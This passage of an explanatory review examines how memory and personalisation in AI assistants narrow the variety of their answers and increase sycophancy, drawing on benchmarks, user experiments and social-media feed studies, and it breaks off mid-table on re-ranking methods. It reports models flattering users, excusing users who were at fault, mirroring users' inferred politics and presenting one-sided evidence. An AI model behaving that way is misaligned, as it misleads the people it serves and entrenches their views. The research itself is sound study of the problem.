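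Another experiment suggests that dilution matters more. The researchers varied how many items each system retrieved for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose ten answers fell into 3.56 classes on average without memory. Retrieving a single conversation with NaiveRAG lowered that average by 1.27 classes, and retrieving a single item with each of three other systems lowered it by between 1.13 and 1.29. One whole conversation therefore narrowed the answers about as much as one extracted fact. With five items, NaiveRAG's loss shrank to 0.85 while mem0's grew to 1.24, probably because four more conversations bring in other subjects, whereas the next four facts in a store like mem0's may well come from the same conversation and concern the same taste.

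The length of the history had a similar effect, as adding unrelated conversations weakened the narrowing without removing it. On a random subset of 200 requests, the researchers varied the number of unrelated conversations around the one with the preference. The four memory systems lost between 1.24 and 1.39 classes when there were none. With 100, MemoryOS lost 0.40 and mem0 lost 0.93.

Each "user" in MemBubble has one consistent taste, but the unrelated conversations in that user's history came from other people in the two collections. The results therefore don't show that long-standing users are safer. A real person who loves jazz guitar will mention it in many conversations, which could make the effect stronger than in MemBubble. That person may also like a dozen other musicians, which could make the effect weaker.

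MemBubble also tests published designs, not the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the memories for every system that extracts them. The two-to-one gap between mem0 and MemoryOS shows that design strongly affects the results, so a commercial assistant's figure can't be inferred from the average.

### Profiles and lists of options

MemBubble tests requests for a single answer, but people often ask for a list of options. PRISK, published in August 2026, tests requests for lists and separates the effect of a profile from that of memory. Wang and colleagues ran 13 models with neither, with each alone and with both. The profile has ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, finances, health and a stated preference. The memories come from past conversations that a language model wrote for each imagined user. In the memory conditions, the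 software first decides whether the question needs memory and, if so, retrieves three passages.

The measure is Useful-Item Recall, the share of the options useful to a user that appear in the answer. The options come from a pool of the models' own suggestions, and a language model judges which of them would suit each user. In a pilot with four requests, the pool stopped growing after about 20 users, so the benchmark's 50 users were probably enough to collect nearly every option the models would suggest. The pool still leaves out any good option that no model suggested to any user.

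| Model | Neither | Profile only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 50.7% |
| Mean of all 13 | 81.3% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% |

Recall fell for every model under every kind of personalisation. With both profile and memory, the losses ranged from 28 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 52 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For most models, the profile alone caused nearly all of the loss, and adding memory changed little. The effect of memory alone varied widely between models. It lowered recall by about 40 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly at all for GPT-5.4-mini.

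Wang and colleagues also examined two requests, one about stress at work and one about extra income, with 20 users each. In 33 of the 40 combinations of user and request, the personalised answer covered fewer options than the unpersonalised one. For a teenage musician, it covered only 13% as many.

These falls are large, but the paper's own regression gives a far smaller estimate. The researchers ran 200 pairs of user and request under all four conditions and estimated how much a profile and a memory each change the score. For recall, which runs from 0 to 1, the coefficient was −0.055 for a profile and −0.025 for memory. By this estimate, a profile lowers recall by 5.5 percentage points, while the table's averages imply 38. The interaction between the two was positive, so the regression implies that using both lowers recall by less than the 8-point sum of their separate effects, compared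 with 42 points in the table.

The mismatch between the regression and the averages occurs only for recall. PRISK also scores answers for irrelevant personal references on a scale from 1 to 5, and the profile's coefficient for that score is −2.05. This equals 51 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 49-point difference in the averages for the 13 models. The two results are about as close for sycophancy.

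A third set of figures in the paper is inconsistent with the first. The researchers reran three models with a profile and memory to check whether the number of retrieved passages matters. With three passages, the same number as in the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5%, compared with 30.6% in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 60.4%, compared with 46.9%.

PRISK is therefore decent evidence that personalised lists leave out options that would have suited the user, since the effect has the same direction in 13 models and in the regression, but it is poor evidence of how many they leave out. The loss could be a few percentage points or around 40, and GPT-5.4's fall from 87.4% to 35.1% is at the high end of the estimates.

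Long lists also tend to score higher on recall, because a short answer cannot cover a large set of useful options. The judge's instructions probably make these sets larger, since they warn against being too restrictive about what counts as useful.

### Which users miss which options

A shorter list is more worrying when it leaves out different things for different users. For the request about extra income, Wang and colleagues compared users with and without a given attribute across 42 options. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if the attribute had no effect.

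The models tended to suggest online surveys, small digital tasks and virtual assistant work to users aged 22 or under, and left out professional work. They gave women more suggestions such as selling crafts or freelance photography, and fewer higher-status options. Users in poor physical health missed out on suggestions of better-paid work such as consulting.

The three results don't deserve equal weight. The difference by age is partly good advice, because few 18-year-olds can sell their services as consultants. The result about health depends on the researchers' decision in advance to treat consulting as a reasonable option for a physically ill person, an example they included in their instructions to the judge. They were probably right, since consulting is often desk work. The difference by gender is the hardest to defend, because being a woman has no bearing on whether someone could consult.

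However, all of this comes from one request. With 42 options, up to about two per attribute would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The users also differed in several ways at once, so a woman in the sample may have got different suggestions because of her job or finances rather than her gender.

### Why answers drift towards what is stored

Two benchmarks from January 2026 offer explanations. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests four memory systems on six models, using 1,700 questions written around the long conversation histories of 20 users. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, which tests whether models can tell when a preference applies.

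One cause is that memory systems retrieve irrelevant memories. When a user who usually talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the system should return nothing. Hu and colleagues found that the systems returned memories anyway, most of them with little similarity to the question. Requiring greater similarity would not be enough to fix this. Feng and colleagues tried to predict from similarity alone whether a preference should be ignored, taken into account or allowed to decide the answer. They were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. The preference is very similar to the request but quite wrong for it.

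Once a memory is in the prompt, models seem to give it a lot of weight. For each new word, a language model computes how much attention to give every earlier word. Hu and colleagues measured this in one small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that a word in the retrieved memories got on average more than twice as much attention as a word in the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, and the set-up encouraged this result. The researchers told the model to act as the user's friend and to use memories, where relevant, to make its reply personal. In the paper's printed example, a question about budgeting, the memory text also ends with an order not to violate any of the user's preferences, which a model that follows instructions ought to attend to.

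The OP-Bench test most relevant to narrowing uses a series of different questions related to one of the user's interests, which is closer to how people use an assistant than repeating one request. The score is 1 minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, so a higher score means more variety. Adding memory lowered the score in all 24 combinations of model and memory system. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.72 without memory to between 0.54 and 0.63, depending on the memory system. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers with memory were closer together than those without it.

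Some of this clustering may be superficial. If every answer about remote work mentions the user's dog, the embeddings move closer together even when the advice differs. The selection of questions is a bigger problem, because a question entered the benchmark only if annotators judged the answer with memory to be inappropriate compared with the one without. This removed about 60% of the questions they reviewed. OP-Bench can therefore show what over-personalisation looks like and which systems are more prone to it, but not how often it happens.

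Feng and colleagues tested the models' judgement more directly by giving each model a preference and a request, and asking it to choose one of three labels. "Ignore" means that the preference is irrelevant, "Support" that it should shape part of the answer, and "Dominate" that it should decide the answer. When the right label was "Ignore", people chose it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Three of the four models did worse than random guessing (33%), which shows that they were biased towards using the preferences they were given.

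The bias was even stronger when the models wrote answers. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 each ignored an irrelevant preference in at most 7% of cases. The standard prompt included an instruction to refer to the user's persona, which would explain some of this, but a version with a warning that some preferences might be inappropriate made almost no difference. The data only partly support Feng and colleagues' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The small Qwen model was by far the best of the four at ignoring preferences when it wrote answers (46%), but the worst at choosing the label.

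They trace the failures to "attraction bias", a tendency of models to reuse words from the prompt. The idea comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), which calls it contextual entrainment. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The paper found that a word's logit rises if the word has appeared in the prompt, even if it was chosen at random.

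A small rise in a logit can have a large effect on variety, because adding x to a word's logit multiplies its odds by eˣ. If a model is equally likely to name any of 20 musicians, each has a 5% chance and the entropy is 4.32 bits. If a memory then raises one musician's logit by 4, the odds of that name rise from 1:19 to about 55:19, a probability of 74%. The entropy falls to 1.92 bits, although the other 19 names are still as likely as each other.

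The evidence that stored preferences narrow an assistant's answers is thin. Feng and colleagues examined one case, in which a user who enjoys a lively home full of guests asks for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference, and a much higher chance with it. However, the researchers chose the words by hand, and one case can't show how common the effect is.

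MemBubble gives a reason to doubt that attraction bias is the whole explanation. If a word's presence in the prompt were enough to narrow the answers, the full history should have narrowed them too. In one case, the history of a user who admires the guitarist Pat Metheny mentions him many times. Given that full history, GPT-5.6 Luna named four other musicians in its ten answers and never mentioned Metheny. A better explanation might be that each conversation in the prompt shifts the answer slightly towards its own subject. With dozens of conversations, these shifts largely offset one another. A memory system removes most of the conversations, so there is less to offset the influence of those that remain.

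### When a narrower answer is a better one

A lower diversity score is evidence of harm only if the user might have wanted the missing answers. A vegetarian, for example, loses nothing when an assistant stops suggesting steak.

RPEval's labels are a reasonable way to decide when narrowing matters. When a preference should dominate, variety among answers that violate it is worthless, but any narrowing around a preference that should be ignored is a mistake. The paper calls one form of this mistake a "filter bubble", in which an answer is confined to the preference when general suggestions would also have been appropriate. The annotators' first judgements matched about 92% of the time, so people mostly agree on which case applies. The invented requests were probably easier to judge than real ones, where the assistant may not know, for example, who a present is for.

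Tan and colleagues designed MemBubble to avoid requests where a stored preference should dominate the answer, by changing the scenario. This works better for some preferences than others. Suppose a user who likes small family-run hotels asks for one kind of place to stay on a weekend writing retreat. An assistant that answers "a small family-run hotel" ten times out of ten shows no variety, but is probably right each time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about whether a stored preference applies to a particular request, and they didn't ask anyone which answers were better.

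The Metheny case is clearer because memory made the answers both narrower and worse. The user asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event, and their admiration for Metheny has no bearing on that choice. They had been writing in French. In seven of its ten answers with MemoryOS, GPT-5.6 Luna proposed Metheny, who is American, as the representative of France. It pointed out the problem in one of those seven.

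It is unknown how many of the 1,000 cases resemble the hotel example and how many resemble the Metheny one. The researchers found that answers lost the most variety in the conditions where they mentioned the user's preference most often. So the answers are narrowing around the preference rather than at random, but that is true of both good and bad personalisation.

PRISK comes closest to an answer, because it counts only options that a judge considers useful to the user. Its six annotators rated the personalised answers almost as highly as the others. But they had to imagine themselves in the user's position, which is a weak substitute for asking the user, and rating one answer doesn't capture what a user misses over a year. A better test would be to show real users the options their assistant had dropped and ask whether they would have liked to see them.

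Narrowing is also worse for a user when one stored fact shapes the answers to a series of related requests, a pattern the OP-Bench questions imitate.

### Fixed histories

None of these benchmarks measures whether an assistant's answers narrow over time, because each one uses a fixed user history. The assistant's answers never enter its memory, and the user never reacts to them. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

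For the feedback loop that critics describe in recommender systems to occur in an assistant, the assistant would have to store users' reactions to its suggestions and use them in later answers. If a user goes to a Metheny concert the assistant suggested and says it was wonderful, the system may store a second, stronger entry about her taste, which would make it less likely to suggest other musicians. If she says she was hoping for something new, it may store that instead, and its suggestions could widen. Users can give feedback to an assistant far more easily than to a video feed, so findings about recommender systems may not apply to assistants, whether those findings show narrowing or not.

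An experiment could follow people for several months, with memory turned on for a random half, and give each person's assistant the same open-ended requests every few weeks. The group without memory is essential because people's interests change anyway, and so do the models, which companies often replace several times a year.

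## Whether personalised systems reinforce people's existing views

An assistant can repeat a user's views without making her more convinced of them, so researchers have studied the two effects separately. To test whether a system makes people more convinced, they randomly assign people to different systems and compare their beliefs afterwards, because opinions also change for other reasons.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

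Most research on whether assistants echo their users calls this sycophancy, a term that covers many behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of them: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what someone did in a personal conflict, supporting a user's politics, and failing to question how a user framed a request for advice. A model could easily do one of these and not the others.

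Two kinds of sycophancy matter for personalisation. Agreement sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user when it should not. For example, a user might ask whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding for no good reason, and the assistant might tell her she did what was right for her. Perspective sycophancy is a model's tendency to answer from the user's viewpoint when it should answer neutrally. For example, a conservative might ask for a neutral explanation of immigration policy and get one built around border security. This is perspective sycophancy even if the explanation never endorses her opinions.

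A model can tailor an answer without a stored profile. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks what "color" a football is. The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, while a user who writes "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind. Few people would object to this, but a model can use political cues in the same way. In an early test from 2023, Tomo Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation, left or right, and then asked about politicians and news outlets. The model tended to make more positive statements about those on the user's side.

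### Advice from an assistant that knows the user

Lazovich stated the user's politics outright. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary chat histories instead. The researchers gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks and told them to use it as they would any other. The students made an average of 90 requests each, about coursework, recipes, money and stress. The researchers then used these histories as context for new requests.

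To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all ten. The researchers rewrote each post as something a student might ask, ending with a version of "Was I wrong?", and gave it to five models. A language model judged the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

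Each model answered without context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile that a language model distilled from that history. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
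| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user 30% of the time, and a regression estimates that this rose by 45 points, to about 75%. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the estimate strictly applies only to students who were neither, and only 8 of the 38 were. The separate terms made no significant difference, which suggests that the average increase across all the students is similar, but 38 people are too few to be sure.

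It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the memories themselves, because the memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the full history had much less effect than a profile distilled from it, so much of the profile's effect may have come from the instruction. The difference could also be due to dilution, which seemed to explain why short memories narrowed answers in Tan and colleagues' results on variety and full histories mostly did not.

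Some of the increase with chat histories isn't due to personalisation. Jain and colleagues also gave the models long machine-written conversations that contained nothing about any user. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, which is most of the increase produced by the students' real histories. Perhaps long prompts make some models more agreeable. Llama sometimes answered long prompts with gibberish, and the researchers had to drop 38% of the student histories from its results.

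GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't change significantly when given either a history or a profile. So a model can have information about a user without flattering them more, although GPT 5.1 still excused the user 41% of the time when it had no information about them.

### Political answers

Jain and colleagues tested perspective sycophancy with two of the models, using chat histories but no memory profiles. They asked each model to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw one answer written with their history and one without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer reflected their own politics. History alone made no significant difference. The estimated change was 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

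A history made up mostly of coursework and recipes may reveal little about a student's politics. The researchers therefore asked each model to guess the student's politics, and the student rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to 2 (very accurate). If the model declined to guess, the score was 0. Each additional point of accuracy was associated with a closer match between the model's answer and the student's views, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

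This fits the idea that models mirror the views they can infer. But the regression doesn't test whether the students whom a model understood well also liked its answers without history more than other students did. Conventional party views are probably easy to guess, and a student who holds them may agree with most of a chatbot's policy proposals anyway. Students rated the two answers differently in 48% of pairs, but this may not reflect much tailoring, because each answer picked one policy out of many, and two answers written without history would often have differed too.

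Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with PRISK, the benchmark that tests models with profiles and memories. They reversed the preference in a user's profile, from favouring A to favouring B, and asked the same question again. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases, which is strong evidence that the stated preference determines which way these answers lean. The researchers appear to have started from requests that had already drawn sycophantic answers, so the figure is not the share of all personalised answers that are sycophantic.

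They also tested 1,000 such requests with 20 different profiles each. For 57.8% of the requests, at least three quarters of the profiles led to a sycophantic answer. Just 5.5% led to sycophancy only with a particular sort of user. Certain requests therefore seem to bring out sycophancy with almost anyone, and the preference in the profile determines its direction.

PRISK scores sycophancy from 0 to 100 across personal conflicts and questions that call for a neutral answer, with higher scores meaning less sycophancy. The 13 models averaged 87 with no information about the user, 67 with retrieved memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 55.1 to 0.9 when it got a profile, while GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 99.5 to 64.6. In the paper's regression, a profile lowered the score by 52 points and memories lowered it by 14. PRISK and the experiment on advice by Jain and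 colleagues both suggest that an explicit description of the user usually matters more than a record of what the user once said.

Neither team could test a commercial memory feature directly. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) did so by hand in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, using three new ChatGPT accounts. They invented one user with views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another with views typical of Democrats. They gave ChatGPT these views, without mentioning a party, either as custom instructions or by chatting until it stored them as memories. Then they asked eight questions, mostly on other subjects, and compared the answers with those ChatGPT gave a user it knew nothing about.

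Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican custom instructions suggested finishing the physical barriers on the border, supporting local school choice and cutting regulation. With the Democratic instructions, its suggestions included automatic voter registration and clean energy, and were similar to those it gave the unknown user. Neither set of instructions covered borders or energy, so the model had inferred a broader political outlook from four opinions. But its account of how climate change affects the world was nearly the same for every user, and its choice of news stories had no visible connection with the user's politics.

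ChatGPT answered most questions only once per user and method, so differences between answers could be due to chance. The researchers measured word overlap as the share of all the distinct words in two answers that appeared in both. The two Republican versions, one with memory and one with custom instructions, shared 23% of their words on average, while the Republican and Democratic versions with memory shared 24%. Word overlap therefore can't separate the effect of politics from chance here, and the finding depends on reading the answers. The answers about border barriers are hard to attribute to chance, but eight questions are too few to show how often this happens.

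While the researchers were creating the memories, ChatGPT stored the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes after a single message. After 20 messages from the Republican user opposing them, it had stored nothing and was still supplying counterarguments, so the researchers had to tell it to remember that view. This was one trial with an old version of the product. But if a memory system stores some opinions more readily than others, it will also echo some users more than others.

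### Whether agreement changes people's minds

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early test of whether chatbots entrench opinions. They randomly assigned 115 people to look up a contentious topic, such as student loan forgiveness, with an ordinary search engine or one of two chatbots. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents, and none used information about the person.

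People who used a chatbot searched for support for their own view more often than people who used a search engine. The share of searches that favoured the person's existing view, minus the share that opposed it, was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. Each person made only three or four searches, so this amounts to about one extra one-sided search for every two people. Everyone then read one article that supported their view and one that opposed it. On a five-point scale, chatbot users' agreement was 1.8 to 1.9 points higher for the supporting article than for the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points higher for search engine users.

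A chatbot that treats everyone alike can lead people to search in a more one-sided way, perhaps because they can ask it leading questions in full sentences. But a few minutes of such searching hardly changed people's stated opinions on the topic. The average change was under 0.1 on a six-point scale in every group, and their essays were equally one-sided whichever system they had used.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot biased towards their existing view, which made their searches even more one-sided. Most people didn't notice the bias. On a scale where 3 meant neutral, they rated the chatbot that favoured their own view at 3.28 and the neutral one at 3.05, but the difference wasn't significant. People did notice when a chatbot was biased against their view, and rated it 2.64. Comparisons with the neutral chatbot are weaker because the researchers reused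 the chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group, rather than randomly assigning people to the neutral and biased systems.

Later experiments with stronger manipulations did change opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The researchers report that chatbots that challenged people's beliefs had the opposite effect. People again considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

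Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed talking to sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but that people's attitudes became more extreme because the chatbots presented facts from one side only. If that is right, removing all the flattery from an assistant could leave most of its effect on opinions in place. Presenting facts from only one side also narrows the output, which connects reinforcement to narrowing.

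The best evidence on personal advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that affirmed what they had done or one that didn't. The affirming chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

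People who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects there were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. One would expect this if people hold firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

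Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on the reply's tone, which was warm or machine-like, or on whether people were told that it came from a person or an AI. Neither made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. An "AI-generated" label would therefore probably not prevent the effect. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

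The non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so the one-point gap combines any increase from affirmation with any decrease from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to leave out a neutral condition, since people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. But without one, the experiment shows how much the choice between approval and disapproval matters, not how far an agreeable assistant moves someone who would otherwise have asked nobody. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* uses the more informative comparison, between an agreeing chatbot and an impartial one that offers several perspectives.

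None of these chatbots had learned anything about the user from earlier conversations, either. They were sycophantic because the researchers had set them up that way. To estimate what memory does to people's beliefs, one has to combine experiments. According to Jain and colleagues, a memory profile led Gemini 2.5 Pro to excuse the user in 45 more cases out of 100. If each extra case had the effect of Cheng and colleagues' live chat, memory would raise users' average sense of being in the right by

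0.45 × 1.04 ≈ 0.47 points

on the seven-point scale. The same sum gives 0.17 points for GPT 4.1 Mini and roughly nothing for GPT 5.1. This is crude, because a reply of 75 words is not an eight-turn chat and the conflicts were different. But it suggests that the effect of memory could range from negligible to moderately large depending on the model, at least for people who ask about conflicts in which they were at fault.

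### How agreement raises confidence

It is tempting to think that only gullible people are at risk. A little probability shows why this may be wrong. Suppose a user is 60% sure that she has spotted a pattern in share prices. She believes that an assistant would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. Each time it agrees, she should double her odds:

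1.5 → 3 → 6 → 12

After the assistant agrees with her three times, she is 92% sure of her view. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly treats the agreement as evidence, when the assistant would have agreed whether or not she was right.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model of this kind, in which even an ideally rational user can develop a delusion while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot's approval makes the user more confident, so she puts forward a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot also approves. The process resembles the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues derived for people and AI models that learn from each other, but it needs only one person.

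A chatbot can reinforce a user's existing view without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" learns nothing from seeing 8, 10, 12 if the real rule is broader, even though the example fits the real rule. An unmodified GPT model held back discovery and raised confidence about as much as one told to confirm the user's guess. People who saw random examples of the real rule discovered it about five times as often.

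An assistant with memory can select evidence that fits a user's views before she has said anything in the current conversation. If it has stored her theory about share prices, for example, it can begin with the evidence that supports it. She may then treat the answer as an independent opinion, although it partly repeats what she said last month.

### Experiments on feeds

Researchers have run longer experiments on social media, where they can alter what people see in everyday life.

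The best-known experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), took place on Facebook during the 2020 US election. For three months, the researchers showed some users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. More than 23,000 people took part. Those with the altered feed saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

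For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. Across four experiments, they gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy opinions.

Two experiments on X had more effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension that re-ordered people's feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer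 towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. This is a small shift. The researchers compare it to about three years of change in the United States, but national averages move slowly.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made opinions more conservative, for example on the war in Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

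| Experiment | What changed | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less content from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change in attitudes |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube videos | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Short viewing sessions | Little change in policy opinions |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 10 days | About 2 points in 100 on feelings towards the other party |
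| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | More conservative opinions, no change in feelings |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No comparable change |

### Why the feed experiments disagree

Length of exposure explains less of the difference between the studies' results than one might expect. The longest of the four studies found no effect, while a ten-day study found one. Short exposure is still a fair objection to the video experiments, since a filter bubble is unlikely to affect people's views in an afternoon, and Liu and colleagues include "short-term" in their title.

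The size of the reduction is a better explanation for the null result. Suppose a Facebook user gets a fifth of her political information from the site, and half of what she sees there comes from like-minded sources. Cutting that half by a third takes it from 50% to about 33%, but the like-minded share of all her political information falls by only about 3 percentage points. A survey could easily miss the effect of such a small change, even if like-minded content does matter. Nyhan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a moderate cut in like-minded content on one platform won't reduce polarisation, but weaker evidence that a lifetime of such content has no effect.

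The experiments also changed different things. A post from a like-minded source may have nothing to do with politics, such as a recipe. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, which contain more of whatever makes people dislike their opponents. A post's content may matter more than which side its author is on. If so, the share of like-minded sources, the obvious measure of a filter bubble, is a poor guide to harm.

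Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Hostile posts changed people's feelings towards the other party. X's algorithm, which promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media, changed opinions on issues in the news but not feelings, so Gauthier and colleagues would have reported no effect if they had asked only about feelings. In both cases, the attitudes that changed were closely related to the content that changed.

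The difference between the effects of switching X's algorithm on and off is probably the most important result for interpreting the others. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that removes personalisation from long-standing users can therefore find no effect even if personalisation had changed them earlier. The Facebook experiment studied existing users, so this could explain its null result.

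The X result shows that a feed can change what people think, which some readers of the Facebook study had come to doubt. But it isn't evidence of reinforcement, because the algorithm moved average opinion in one direction, whereas an echo chamber would move liberals to the left and conservatives to the right. The Facebook and YouTube experiments tested more directly whether feeds mostly harden the views people already have, and found little evidence that they do.

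### From feeds to assistants

Assistants appear to have much stronger effects than feeds, partly because researchers measured the two differently. A single chat about a quarrel shifted people's answers by one point out of seven, while three months of an altered Facebook feed had no measurable effect. Cheng and colleagues compared approving responses with disapproving ones, and asked about the subject of the chat immediately afterwards. Feed researchers asked about broad political attitudes after weeks in which people also talked to friends, watched television and lived through an election. The difference Cheng and colleagues found might well have been smaller if they had asked the same questions a month later.

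Some of the gap is probably real, though, because an assistant responds to the user's own reasons, while a post in a feed addresses nobody in particular. There is good evidence that responding this way can have a lasting effect, although it comes from an assistant that argued against its users. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4 rebutted their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still present two months later. An assistant that defended people's reasons might be at least as persuasive, since it would meet less resistance.

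This also means an assistant can know a user's views without having to repeat them. The rebuttals worked because they were personalised, whereas a feed can only show someone another article, which they can scroll past.

How much assistants reinforce people's views in practice also depends on what people ask. In Jain and colleagues' data, the models often declined to guess a student's politics, presumably because the student had seldom mentioned any. Such a student gets very little political exposure from an assistant, so the Facebook result may be a reasonable guide to the assistant's effect. Personal advice is different. It is one of the most common uses of these systems, and a user who wants support will describe the conflict from her own side. Someone who discusses her marriage with an assistant every evening gets far more exposure than any feed experiment has provided, on a subject where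 she has few other sources and her spouse isn't there to object.

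## Whether diversity can be restored without giving up personalisation

Turning personalisation off would restore whatever variety it had removed, but a vegetarian would then have to mention her diet whenever she asked for a recipe. Developers would rather keep the useful personalisation and remove only the narrowing. They have several workable methods for recommender systems, because software can rearrange a list of existing items before the user sees it. But for assistants, the simple fixes that researchers have tried did not make outputs as varied as they were without memory, and researchers have tested the more elaborate fixes mostly for other purposes, such as factual accuracy.

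### Re-ranking a list

A recommender scores each candidate item separately, so its top ten can be ten versions of the same thing. Re-ranking keeps the scores but changes how the software picks from them. The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced for search results in 1998. It fills the list one place at a time, each time with the item i that has the highest value of

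λ × rel(i) − (1 − λ) × max sim(i, j)

Here rel(i) is item i's predicted relevance to the user, and max sim(i, j) is its similarity to the most similar item j already in the list. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much relevance counts.

Suppose a site has room for two films and three candidates:

| Film | Relevance | Similarity to A |
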